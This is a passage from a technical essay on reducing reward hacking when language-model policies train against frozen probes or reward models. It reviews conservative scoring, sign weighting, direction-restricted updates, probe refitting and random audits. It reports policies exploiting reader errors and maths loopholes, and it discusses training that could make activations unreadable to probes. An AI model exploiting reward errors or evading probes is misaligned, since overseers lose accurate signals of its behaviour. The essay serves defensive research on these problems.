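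$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[\hat r(x) - \hat g(x)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0),$$

where $\hat r$ is the reader score, $\hat g$ is the uncertainty and $p_0$ is the original generator. They keep the KL penalty because it has a separate job, which is to stop the generator from producing things that are not natural images at all.

If the reader's error on every output is at most $\hat g$, the conservative score never exceeds true quality, so no amount of training can get the policy a high score for a bad output. But a good output can score up to $2\hat g$ below its true quality, because the reader's score may be $\hat g$ too low before the penalty subtracts another $\hat g$.

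One of their two ways to estimate uncertainty uses the geometry of the training data. For a linear probe, their formula reduces to

$$\hat g = \kappa\sqrt{\mu\, h^\top (H^\top H + \mu I)^{-1} h},$$

where each row of $H$ is one training example's activations, $\mu$ is the penalty on large weights, and $\kappa$ sets the strength. Take 1,000 examples and set $\kappa = \mu = 1$. An output displaced by one unit along a direction in which the training activations have a variance of 1 loses about 0.03. Along a direction with a variance of 0.0001, where the weights were poorly determined, it loses about 0.95.

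The formula works less well for companion features. In the earlier two-feature probe, $s = 0.8c + 0.6k$, an answer whose companion feature $k$ was 3 too high scored 1.8 too much. With 1,000 training examples, $\hat g$ for that answer is only about 0.22, because the data determine the weight on $k$ quite precisely even though the resulting rule fails on this answer. A strength of $\kappa \approx 8$ would cancel the error, but it would also subtract nearly 8 points from any answer, good or bad, displaced by one unit along the direction with a variance of 0.0001.

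The second way is to fit several readers to resampled training data and use the lowest of their scores. Uehara and colleagues used four readers in the image experiment. Both versions scored higher than training without the uncertainty term, and the images still matched their prompts. The researchers published the comparison only as plots. They found similar improvements when designing DNA and RNA sequences, using rewards learned from about 700,000 and 300,000 measured sequences.

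They also used the true reward to decide when to stop training and how strong to make the uncertainty term, with a budget of 2,400 evaluations per method in the sequence experiments, so conservative scoring still needs some trusted measurements. The guarantee for conservative scoring also assumes that the reader could represent the true reward exactly if it had enough data. That assumption fails when the probed model lacks a fact or concept needed to judge the output.

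### Why probes on the same network share errors

Using several probes helps only if they disagree about the outputs that one of them scores wrongly. Probes on the same frozen network all receive the same activations, so none of them can distinguish a true answer from a false one if the network represents both the same way. Their agreement will then look like certainty even when they are all wrong.

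Resampling the training data doesn't remove companion features either. Fitting many copies of the two-feature probe to different samples of 1,000 examples will give weights on $k$ that vary around 0.6 with a standard deviation of about 0.07, so practically all the copies will overrate the answer with the inflated $k$. Taking the lowest of four copies' scores would typically reduce the error from 1.8 to about 1.6.

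*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found a similar limit with full reward models. It tested groups of models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed and groups that also differed in their pretraining seed. Both kinds of group worked better than a single model, and those with different pretraining seeds generalized better than those without. Policies still exploited some errors that every model in a group made. Probes on one frozen network share all their pretraining, so we should expect them to have more errors in common than the models in either kind of group.

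Developers can make the readers differ more by giving each one a different version of the network. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites an earlier comparison in which groups of LoRA models resisted reward hacking better than groups of linear heads. LoRA adds a small set of trainable weights to a network, so each model computes somewhat different activations. This requires running the network once for each reader, whereas extra linear probes add almost no computation.

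### Weighting answers by how easily their sign flips

Two methods from 2026 keep the reader's score unchanged but alter how the policy learns from it. The first, in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, starts from the advantage, which is an answer's score minus the average for its group. The sign of the advantage determines whether training makes the answer more or less likely, so the most harmful error in an answer's score is one that flips this sign.

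For a linear reader, the advantage of answer $j$ is $A_j = w^\top(h_j - \bar h)$, where $\bar h$ is the average activation vector in the group. Changing the weights by a vector of length $\epsilon$ changes $A_j$ by at most $\epsilon\|h_j - \bar h\|$. The smallest change that can flip the sign is therefore

$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j - \bar h\|}.$$

The method multiplies each advantage by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta_j$. Answers with a large $\Delta_j$ keep most of their influence. Those with $\Delta_j$ below $\epsilon$ get a negative weight, which flips the sign of their advantage and reverses their effect on training.

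In the two-feature example, suppose the group average is zero for both features. A truly better answer, with $c = 1$ and the usual $k = 0.9$, has an advantage of 1.34. A misread answer, with $c = 0$ and $k = 3$, has an advantage of 1.8, so ordinary training would reinforce it more. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the better answer's advantage falls to 0.67 and the misread answer's falls to 0.30, because the misread answer's activations are much further from the average.

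The researchers tested the method on summaries and general instructions. The table gives the percentage of answers that a separate reward model or language model rated above reference answers. BSPO restricts the policy to behaviour that its starting point supports. AdvPO is a form of conservative scoring that uses the reward model's training data.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B |
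|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.7 | 27.3 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| Ordinary training with KL penalty | 21.0 | 66.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
| Three reward models, penalty for disagreement | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| BSPO | 40.4 | 78.3 | 31.3 | 43.8 |
| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| Sign weighting | 60.0 | 66.0 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

Sign weighting did best in three of these four settings, but slightly worse than ordinary training in the fourth. The group of three reward models did worse than a single one on summaries but better on instructions. The researchers used smaller models in the group to keep the total size comparable, but larger ones did no better on the Pythia summaries.

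On those summaries, sign weighting ended 39 points above ordinary training, but perfectly timed early stopping would have gained about 35 of those points. A simpler version that used only the size of the advantage reached 54.3%, so most of the improvement came from giving less weight to answers the reader scored close to the average. Reducing their weight would not help much against a misread answer that scored far above the rest.

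Sign weighting does not replace the KL penalty either. At $\beta = 0.001$, true quality collapsed with or without sign weighting. The developer also has to choose $\epsilon$, and the researchers chose theirs by checking which value gave the best true quality.

### Restricting the direction of weight changes

The second method limits how the policy's weights can change. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang et al., 2026) compares a run in which the policy learned to cheat with one in which it did not. In the run without cheating, the main direction of the weight changes stayed similar between steps 20 and 80, with similarity averaging about 0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical. In the run with cheating, the similarity was about 0.2 lower.

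They therefore start with a few steps of ordinary supervised training on clean data. For each weight matrix, they find the $K$ main directions in which those steps changed the layer's output. During reinforcement learning, they replace each gradient $G$ with

$$G' = U\Lambda U^\top G,$$

where the columns of $U$ are the trusted directions and $\Lambda$ gives more weight to those that mattered most in the clean steps. The policy cannot learn anything that would require changing a layer's output in other directions.

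The test used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on about 24,000 maths problems with a loophole that let the model earn the reward without really solving them. The table gives the true reward, measured without the loophole. Gradient regularization and sharpness-aware training are earlier methods that make updates smoother without restricting their direction.

| Method | Peak | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
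|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Sharpness-aware training | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| One trusted direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Five trusted directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Ten trusted directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

These are large differences, but Deng and colleagues call the study preliminary. They report that the policy with one trusted direction had not learned to exploit the loophole after 400 steps, while those with five and ten did not learn to until about step 200. If their batch size counts individual answers, two passes take about 190 steps, so the last column stops just before the point at which the policies with five and ten directions may have learned the exploit.

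The link between update direction and cheating also needs more testing. Learning a useful new skill might change the direction of the updates, and a policy might learn to exploit a probe without leaving the trusted directions. For example, if the policy learns from the clean examples to write confident correct answers, updates in the same directions might lead it to write confident wrong ones.

Neither group tested its method on a frozen probe. The loophole in the maths problems did not involve a learned reader. The sign-weighting formula applies exactly to a linear probe on a frozen network, but the researchers trained every weight of their reward models before holding them fixed. Both methods would be easy to add to a probe-reward experiment, and sign weighting needs only the probe's weights and the activations that the frozen copy already computes.

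### The cost to unfamiliar good answers

All these methods use some form of unfamiliarity to identify risky outputs, but a good answer can be unfamiliar too. In the sign-weighting example, the better answer might also have an unusual format that moves its activations by 3 in a direction the probe ignores. Its advantage would still be 1.34 before weighting but −0.30 after, so training would make the better answer less likely.

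The sign-weighting experiments showed a similar drawback. For the Qwen2.5 1.5B policy that wrote summaries, the researchers raised the share of answers given a negative weight from 10% to 50%. The reward model's average accuracy on the policy's outputs rose from 67.1% to 71.7%, because the policy kept to outputs that the reward model could judge well, but the policy's win rate fell from 66.0% to 53.6%. Choosing the number of trusted directions involves the same tradeoff. Deng and colleagues found that using fewer directions suppressed cheating more strongly but left the policy less room to learn.

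A policy restricted in this way can still produce outputs unlike those it has already seen. Uehara and colleagues removed the best 5% of DNA sequences from one set of training data, and their conservatively trained generator still designed sequences better than any that remained, as judged by a separate model. This can work when a new output combines familiar features in a new way, but it is less likely to work when the output depends on something the probe never learned.

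The penalty therefore grows with the capability gap. Suppose the starting policy names the Judaean revolt only 2% of the time, and a later version has looked up the answer and always names it. The KL divergence on that question is $\log 50 \approx 3.9$, the same as if the later version always gave a false answer that was equally rare under the starting policy.

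## Refitting or replacing the reader

Keeping the policy close to outputs like those the reader was fitted on limits the policy more as it learns things the reader's network was never trained on. Developers can instead refit the probe on the same frozen network, using labels for the policy's recent outputs. They can also fit a new probe on a newer model unrelated to the policy, or on a frozen copy of the current policy.

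| Update | Label cost | Error repaired | New risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refit on the same network | A batch of recent outputs each time | Misreadings that the old activations can tell apart | The policy finds the refitted probe's errors |
| Newer independent model | Recent outputs, plus a larger set for validation | Some of the missing knowledge | Unknown errors, and trouble reading the policy's text |
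| Recent copy of the policy | Recent outputs, plus a larger set for validation | Most of the capability gap | Whatever training has done to the policy's representations |

### Refitting on the same network

Refitting helps if the network's activations already distinguish the outputs that the probe confuses. Suppose they contain a noisy trace of the concept, $a = c + e$, where the noise $e$ has variance 0.19. They also contain the companion feature $k$, whose correlation with $c$ is again 0.9. A least-squares fit on ordinary answers gives

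$$s = 0.5a + 0.45k,$$

so an answer whose $k$ is 3 too high scores 1.35 too much. Now add an equal number of the policy's recent answers, in which $k$ has the same variance but no longer tracks $c$. The refitted probe is about $0.81a + 0.09k$, and the same answer scores only 0.26 too much.

If the network has no information about the concept, $a$ is pure noise and the original probe is $0.9k$. Refitting on only recent answers reduces the weight on $k$ to zero, so every answer gets the same score. A reader that had scored the Persian war higher because it sounded plausible would stop doing so, but it still could not score the Judaean revolt higher.

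Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried a repair of this kind in *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to write programming puzzles for a smaller model to solve. A puzzle counted as useful if the smaller model solved it in one to three of eight attempts. Running those attempts during training would have been slow, so they used a probe on a frozen copy of the puzzle writer to predict usefulness instead.

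Training against this probe doubled the share of useful puzzles, but nearly three quarters of the output was about sorting. The researchers then collected the probe's false positives, valid puzzles that it scored highly but that turned out too easy or too hard. They trained a second probe to reject these, and in a new run they rewarded each valid puzzle with the lower of the two probes' scores.

| Reward | Useful puzzles | Valid puzzles | Share of the commonest topic |
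|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.1% | 66.5% | 31.8% |
| Original probe | 20.0% | 90.9% | 73.5% |
| Lower of the two scores | 15.3% | 84.0% | 32.1% |
| Auxiliary probe alone | 1.8% | 99.7% | 99.9% of valid puzzles |

With both probes, the policy kept about half of the improvement and nearly all of its original variety. With the auxiliary probe alone, it failed in a new way by switching to very easy puzzles about manipulating text, probably because the probe's negative examples came from the earlier run and didn't teach it to reject easy puzzles in general. The runs with the auxiliary probe used one seed each, so the exact figures are uncertain.

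*ActProbe* (2026) retrains its robot-failure detector from scratch after every policy update, using up to 400 recent episodes and a fixed set of 200 from the starting policy. The fixed set guards against a similar gap by supplying enough failures to learn from once the policy mostly succeeds.

### What repeated rounds achieve

The most systematic evidence on repeated updates comes from reward models. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of labelling, reward-model training and policy training, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human judges. In each round, they had the gold model label pairs of the current policy's answers to 1,000 instructions, then trained a new reward model from the same starting network. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the reward models had 70 million.

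With a single round, the gold score became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL divergences, as long as the policy restarted from its original checkpoint each time. Pooling the labels from every round worked better than using only the newest labels or a fixed-size sample from all rounds. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. In every round, the reward model's scores diverged from the gold scores again when the policy moved beyond the newly labelled outputs.

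Restarting the policy mattered as much as improving the reward model. When Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi continued from the previous round's policy, it overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. They attribute this to the policy's outputs becoming less varied. A better reward can only reinforce good answers that the policy still sometimes produces, so a developer who updates the reader too late may have to discard some training. Averaging the policy's weights with those of its starting point helped on average but did not fix the worst runs.

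A refitted probe may gain less from repeated rounds than these reward models did. Each round trained the whole reward model, so its activations could change to represent new distinctions. Refitting a probe on a frozen network leaves the activations unchanged. The frozen classifier in the comparison by Yang and colleagues had the same limitation and gained little from extra data.

### Moving to an independent model

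A newer model may have learned facts that the old reader lacks. In the example where the policy is right 95% of the time and the reader 80%, the policy loses 15 points of accuracy by deferring to the reader. With a new reader that is right 90% of the time, it would lose 5 points.

The developer can reuse the old labels by running the text they belong to through the new network. But that text came from an earlier policy, so the developer also needs labels for the current policy's outputs. The old probe's weights are useless on the new activations, and the developer must again choose a layer and a way of combining tokens. Wolf, Watts and colleagues compared 48 such configurations for each of their mathematics and puzzle probes.

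They also found that accuracy and calibration were not enough to choose a probe. A probe can do well on test data but give nearly the same score to everything the current policy writes, which leaves training with almost no signal. So they measured how much the reward varied across 512 outputs from the starting policy. This variance ranged from 0.008 to 0.145 across four probes, and the gains from training were more closely related to variance than to accuracy. Four probes are too few to establish a rule, but the check is easy to run because it needs no labels.

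A reader can train a policy built from a different base model. Wolf, Watts and colleagues used their Qwen-based reader, unchanged, to train a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The share of the Mistral model's programming puzzles that were useful rose from 5.2% to 9.6%, and the share of its mathematics problems that were useful rose from 7.4% to 26.4%. A third model, Phi-3.5-mini, improved less on the programming puzzles. These runs did not test whether a more knowledgeable reader closes a capability gap.

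A fixed test set may also fail to show which new reader is better. Wong and colleagues compared four language-model judges that were about equally accurate before training. The more capable judges tended to lose less accuracy as the policy trained against them. Policies trained with the judge GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of the programming problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3 235B. A short trial run with trusted labels would therefore be a better check on a new reader than a fixed test set.

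An independent reader may also have trouble with the policy's language. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers changed a model's language more than supervised training did when the task was new to the model. Models that started identical but were trained with different random seeds also became worse at reading one another's text. A newer model could therefore be more capable than the old reader and still interpret the policy's text less accurately.

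### Moving to a recent copy of the policy

Using a copy of the current policy as the reader avoids the language problem, and the copy starts with everything the policy has learned. *ProRe* (2025), which describes a system for judging agents that operate graphical interfaces, suggests that an evaluator and a policy built on the same model could improve each other. The paper leaves reinforcement learning with the system to future work, so this idea is still untested.

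However, the copy also inherits the effects of the old reader's mistakes. If training rewarded false corrections, the policy may now represent them much as it represents true ones. A new probe on the copy would then have less information for telling the two apart than a probe on the original network. The developer can check for this by fitting probes to both networks with the same labels and comparing them on the same outputs.

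The time between copies also matters. A developer who makes a new copy after every update effectively has a live reader, which risks the representation drift that Wong and colleagues observed. Longer intervals keep more of the protection that freezing gives, but let the capability gap grow between copies.

### Signs that an update is due

To check whether the reader still works, the developer has to compare its scores with trusted labels on a random sample of the policy's latest outputs. A rising score is not evidence that the reader works, because scores also rise during overoptimization.

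Suppose the reader gives 400 new outputs an average score of 0.75, and a trusted grader accepts 60% of them. The standard error is about 0.025, so chance cannot plausibly explain the gap. Based on cost estimates from Prasad and colleagues, each label would cost about 3.5 cents, or $14 for the whole sample.

The outputs have to be recent because training makes the reader's errors more common. In the earlier tilting example, the reader misread 0.01% of the original policy's outputs, so a sample of 400 would probably contain no errors. At $\beta = 0.05$ it misread 4.5%, so a sample of the same size would contain about 18.

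Averages can hide a change in the kind of error. Wolf, Watts and colleagues also trained a model to insert bugs into real software for another model to repair. The average reward rose from 0.04 to 0.35, partly because more of the bugs were valid. Among bugs with enough repair attempts to judge, the share at the intended difficulty rose only from 22% to 27%, while the share the other model never repaired rose from 17% to 55%. A developer who labeled the new bugs would know to refit the probe with more examples of bugs that are too hard.

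Another warning sign is disagreement with a held-out reader, which the developer fits to a separate set of labels, preferably on a different network, and never uses as a reward. If its scores level off while the training reader's keep rising, the policy may be exploiting an error that only the training reader makes. Agreement is less informative, because the held-out judges in the coding experiment lost accuracy along with the one used in training.

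After labeling outputs has revealed a problem, the developer still has to find what the mistakes have in common. Wong and colleagues had a language model list features of the policy's outputs, then tested which were associated with the judge's mistakes. One such feature appeared in 5% of cheating programs without a monitor and in 29% when the judge supplied a penalty. Extra labels for outputs with that feature would be especially useful when refitting a probe.

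### Sending uncertain cases to a costlier judge

A developer can also use an expensive judge during training without paying for it to score every output. If the probe's scores are well calibrated, the probe is most likely to be wrong on outputs that score near 0.5, and the judge can decide those. At the prices Prasad and colleagues estimated, sending the judge 5% of the outputs in the first 300 steps would cost about $17,000, a twentieth of the price of sending it all of them.

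Sending the judge only outputs with uncertain probe scores helps with ambiguous cases, but it misses the errors that training reinforces most. A bad output that scores 0.99 counts as certain, so it never reaches the judge. Refitting the probe on the judge's labels would not help much either, because they would cover few of these high-scoring errors.

Sending some outputs at random, whatever their score, fixes this. Let $s$ be the probe's score, $t$ the judge's score and $p$ the probability of a check. Set $b = 1$ for an output that the judge checks and $b = 0$ otherwise, and use the reward

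$$r = s + \frac{b}{p}(t - s).$$

Suppose each output is checked with probability $p$, and a checked output receives a reward of $s + (t-s)/p$ instead of the probe's score $s$, where $t$ is the score from the check. The average reward is then $t$, so misleading the probe gains the policy nothing on average. However, random checking adds a variance of $(t-s)^2(1-p)/p$. With $p = 0.05$, a bad output ($t = 0$) that the probe scores 0.99 receives 0.99 in 95% of cases and about −18.8 in the rest. Rewards this uneven can make training unstable, and clipping them restores some of the advantage of misleading the probe. Checking high-scoring outputs more often reduces the variance where misleading the probe would raise the reward most.

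All this assumes that the judge that uses more compute is right, which is not guaranteed. When Wong and colleagues let their judges reason before giving a verdict, accuracy at the end of training improved for Qwen3 235B but worsened for GLM 5.1.

### Whether retraining makes later probes worse

Refitting is controversial because developers also want probes for auditing the finished model. Neel Nanda, who co-authored the coding experiments, argues in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that refitting a probe every 100 steps or so is more worrying than using a fixed one. A model can escape a fixed probe by representing the concept along a different direction, but a new probe can probably find it there after training. If developers keep refitting the probe, changing direction helps only briefly. Over time, training would favour representations that no simple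 probe can read, which could also defeat other interpretability tools. Nanda grants that refitting would probably make training more effective, and he presents his concern as a guess that needs testing.

The concern that training will make a policy's activations harder to read is strongest when the probe reads the live policy. When developers refit a probe on an old frozen network, training may favour text that the old network cannot judge, but it does not reward the policy for making its own activations harder to read. The concern returns when developers move the probe to recent copies of the policy, especially if they do it often. A LessWrong post, *training on interpretability probes is bad in proportion to…*, similarly argues that the harm depends on how strong the pressure is and how far the model can hide a feature without impairing its own reasoning.

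*Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) tested whether new probes still work after a model is trained against fixed ones. The study used Gemma-3-1B, a small model that had not yet learned to avoid toxic replies, and fitted each linear probe to 500 examples.

The first method was direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The untrained model wrote five replies to each toxic comment, and the replies that the probe scored least and most toxic formed the training pair. The second method was ordinary fine-tuning on toxic comments with the probe's score added to the loss, so gradients passed through the probe into the model.

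The table gives the share of toxic replies and the AUCs of three groups of probes. Held-out probes came from separate data and were not used in training, while new probes used the trained model's activations. Before training, 22% to 23% of replies were toxic.

| Training | Toxic replies | Training probes | Held-out probes | New probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences, text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
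| Preferences, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preferences, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning, no probe penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

After fine-tuning with one probe, a newly fitted probe recovered the detection ability that the old one had lost. Ten probes reduced toxicity no more than one did in either fine-tuning or preference training. Wehner and Fritz conclude that groups of probes are largely unnecessary when developers can fit new ones after training. Ten probes did give higher AUCs than one in preference training, but this could be chance because each condition used only one seed.

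Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference training preserved the probes because it rewards the model for keeping the features they read. A simpler explanation is that the probes scored the replies only once, using the untrained model's activations, so later drift in the activations could not distort the scores. Neither explanation fully accounts for the low AUCs after training with a text classifier, which also scored the replies in advance, but noise might. If Wehner and Fritz computed these AUCs on the same 100 prompts they used to measure toxicity, only about 11 replies were toxic, and the standard error would be 0.07 to 0.09.

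The experiment supports the more optimistic half of Nanda's argument, that new probes can still work after training against a fixed one. It does not test the other half, because Wehner and Fritz never refitted a probe during training. Toxicity is also easy to recognize in text, so the result may not extend to concepts such as deception.

The argument for refitting is that a fixed probe keeps its errors, so further training keeps rewarding the policy for exploiting them. In an experiment in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), agents in simulated environments learned from a reward model frozen after an initial phase. This worked when the reward model already captured the true reward, but otherwise the agents exploited its errors and their performance collapsed. The ETH Zurich group also got much better behaviour by refitting its live probe than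 by leaving it fixed.

With a frozen reader, developers can correct errors without giving up later audits. They can refit the probe on the old network as long as its activations still contain the necessary information, and fit an audit probe to the policy only after training ends. If the old network knows too little to judge the policy, developers can replace it with an independent model or with repeated copies of the policy. An independent model puts less pressure on the policy's own representations, but developers have to find one that knows enough.
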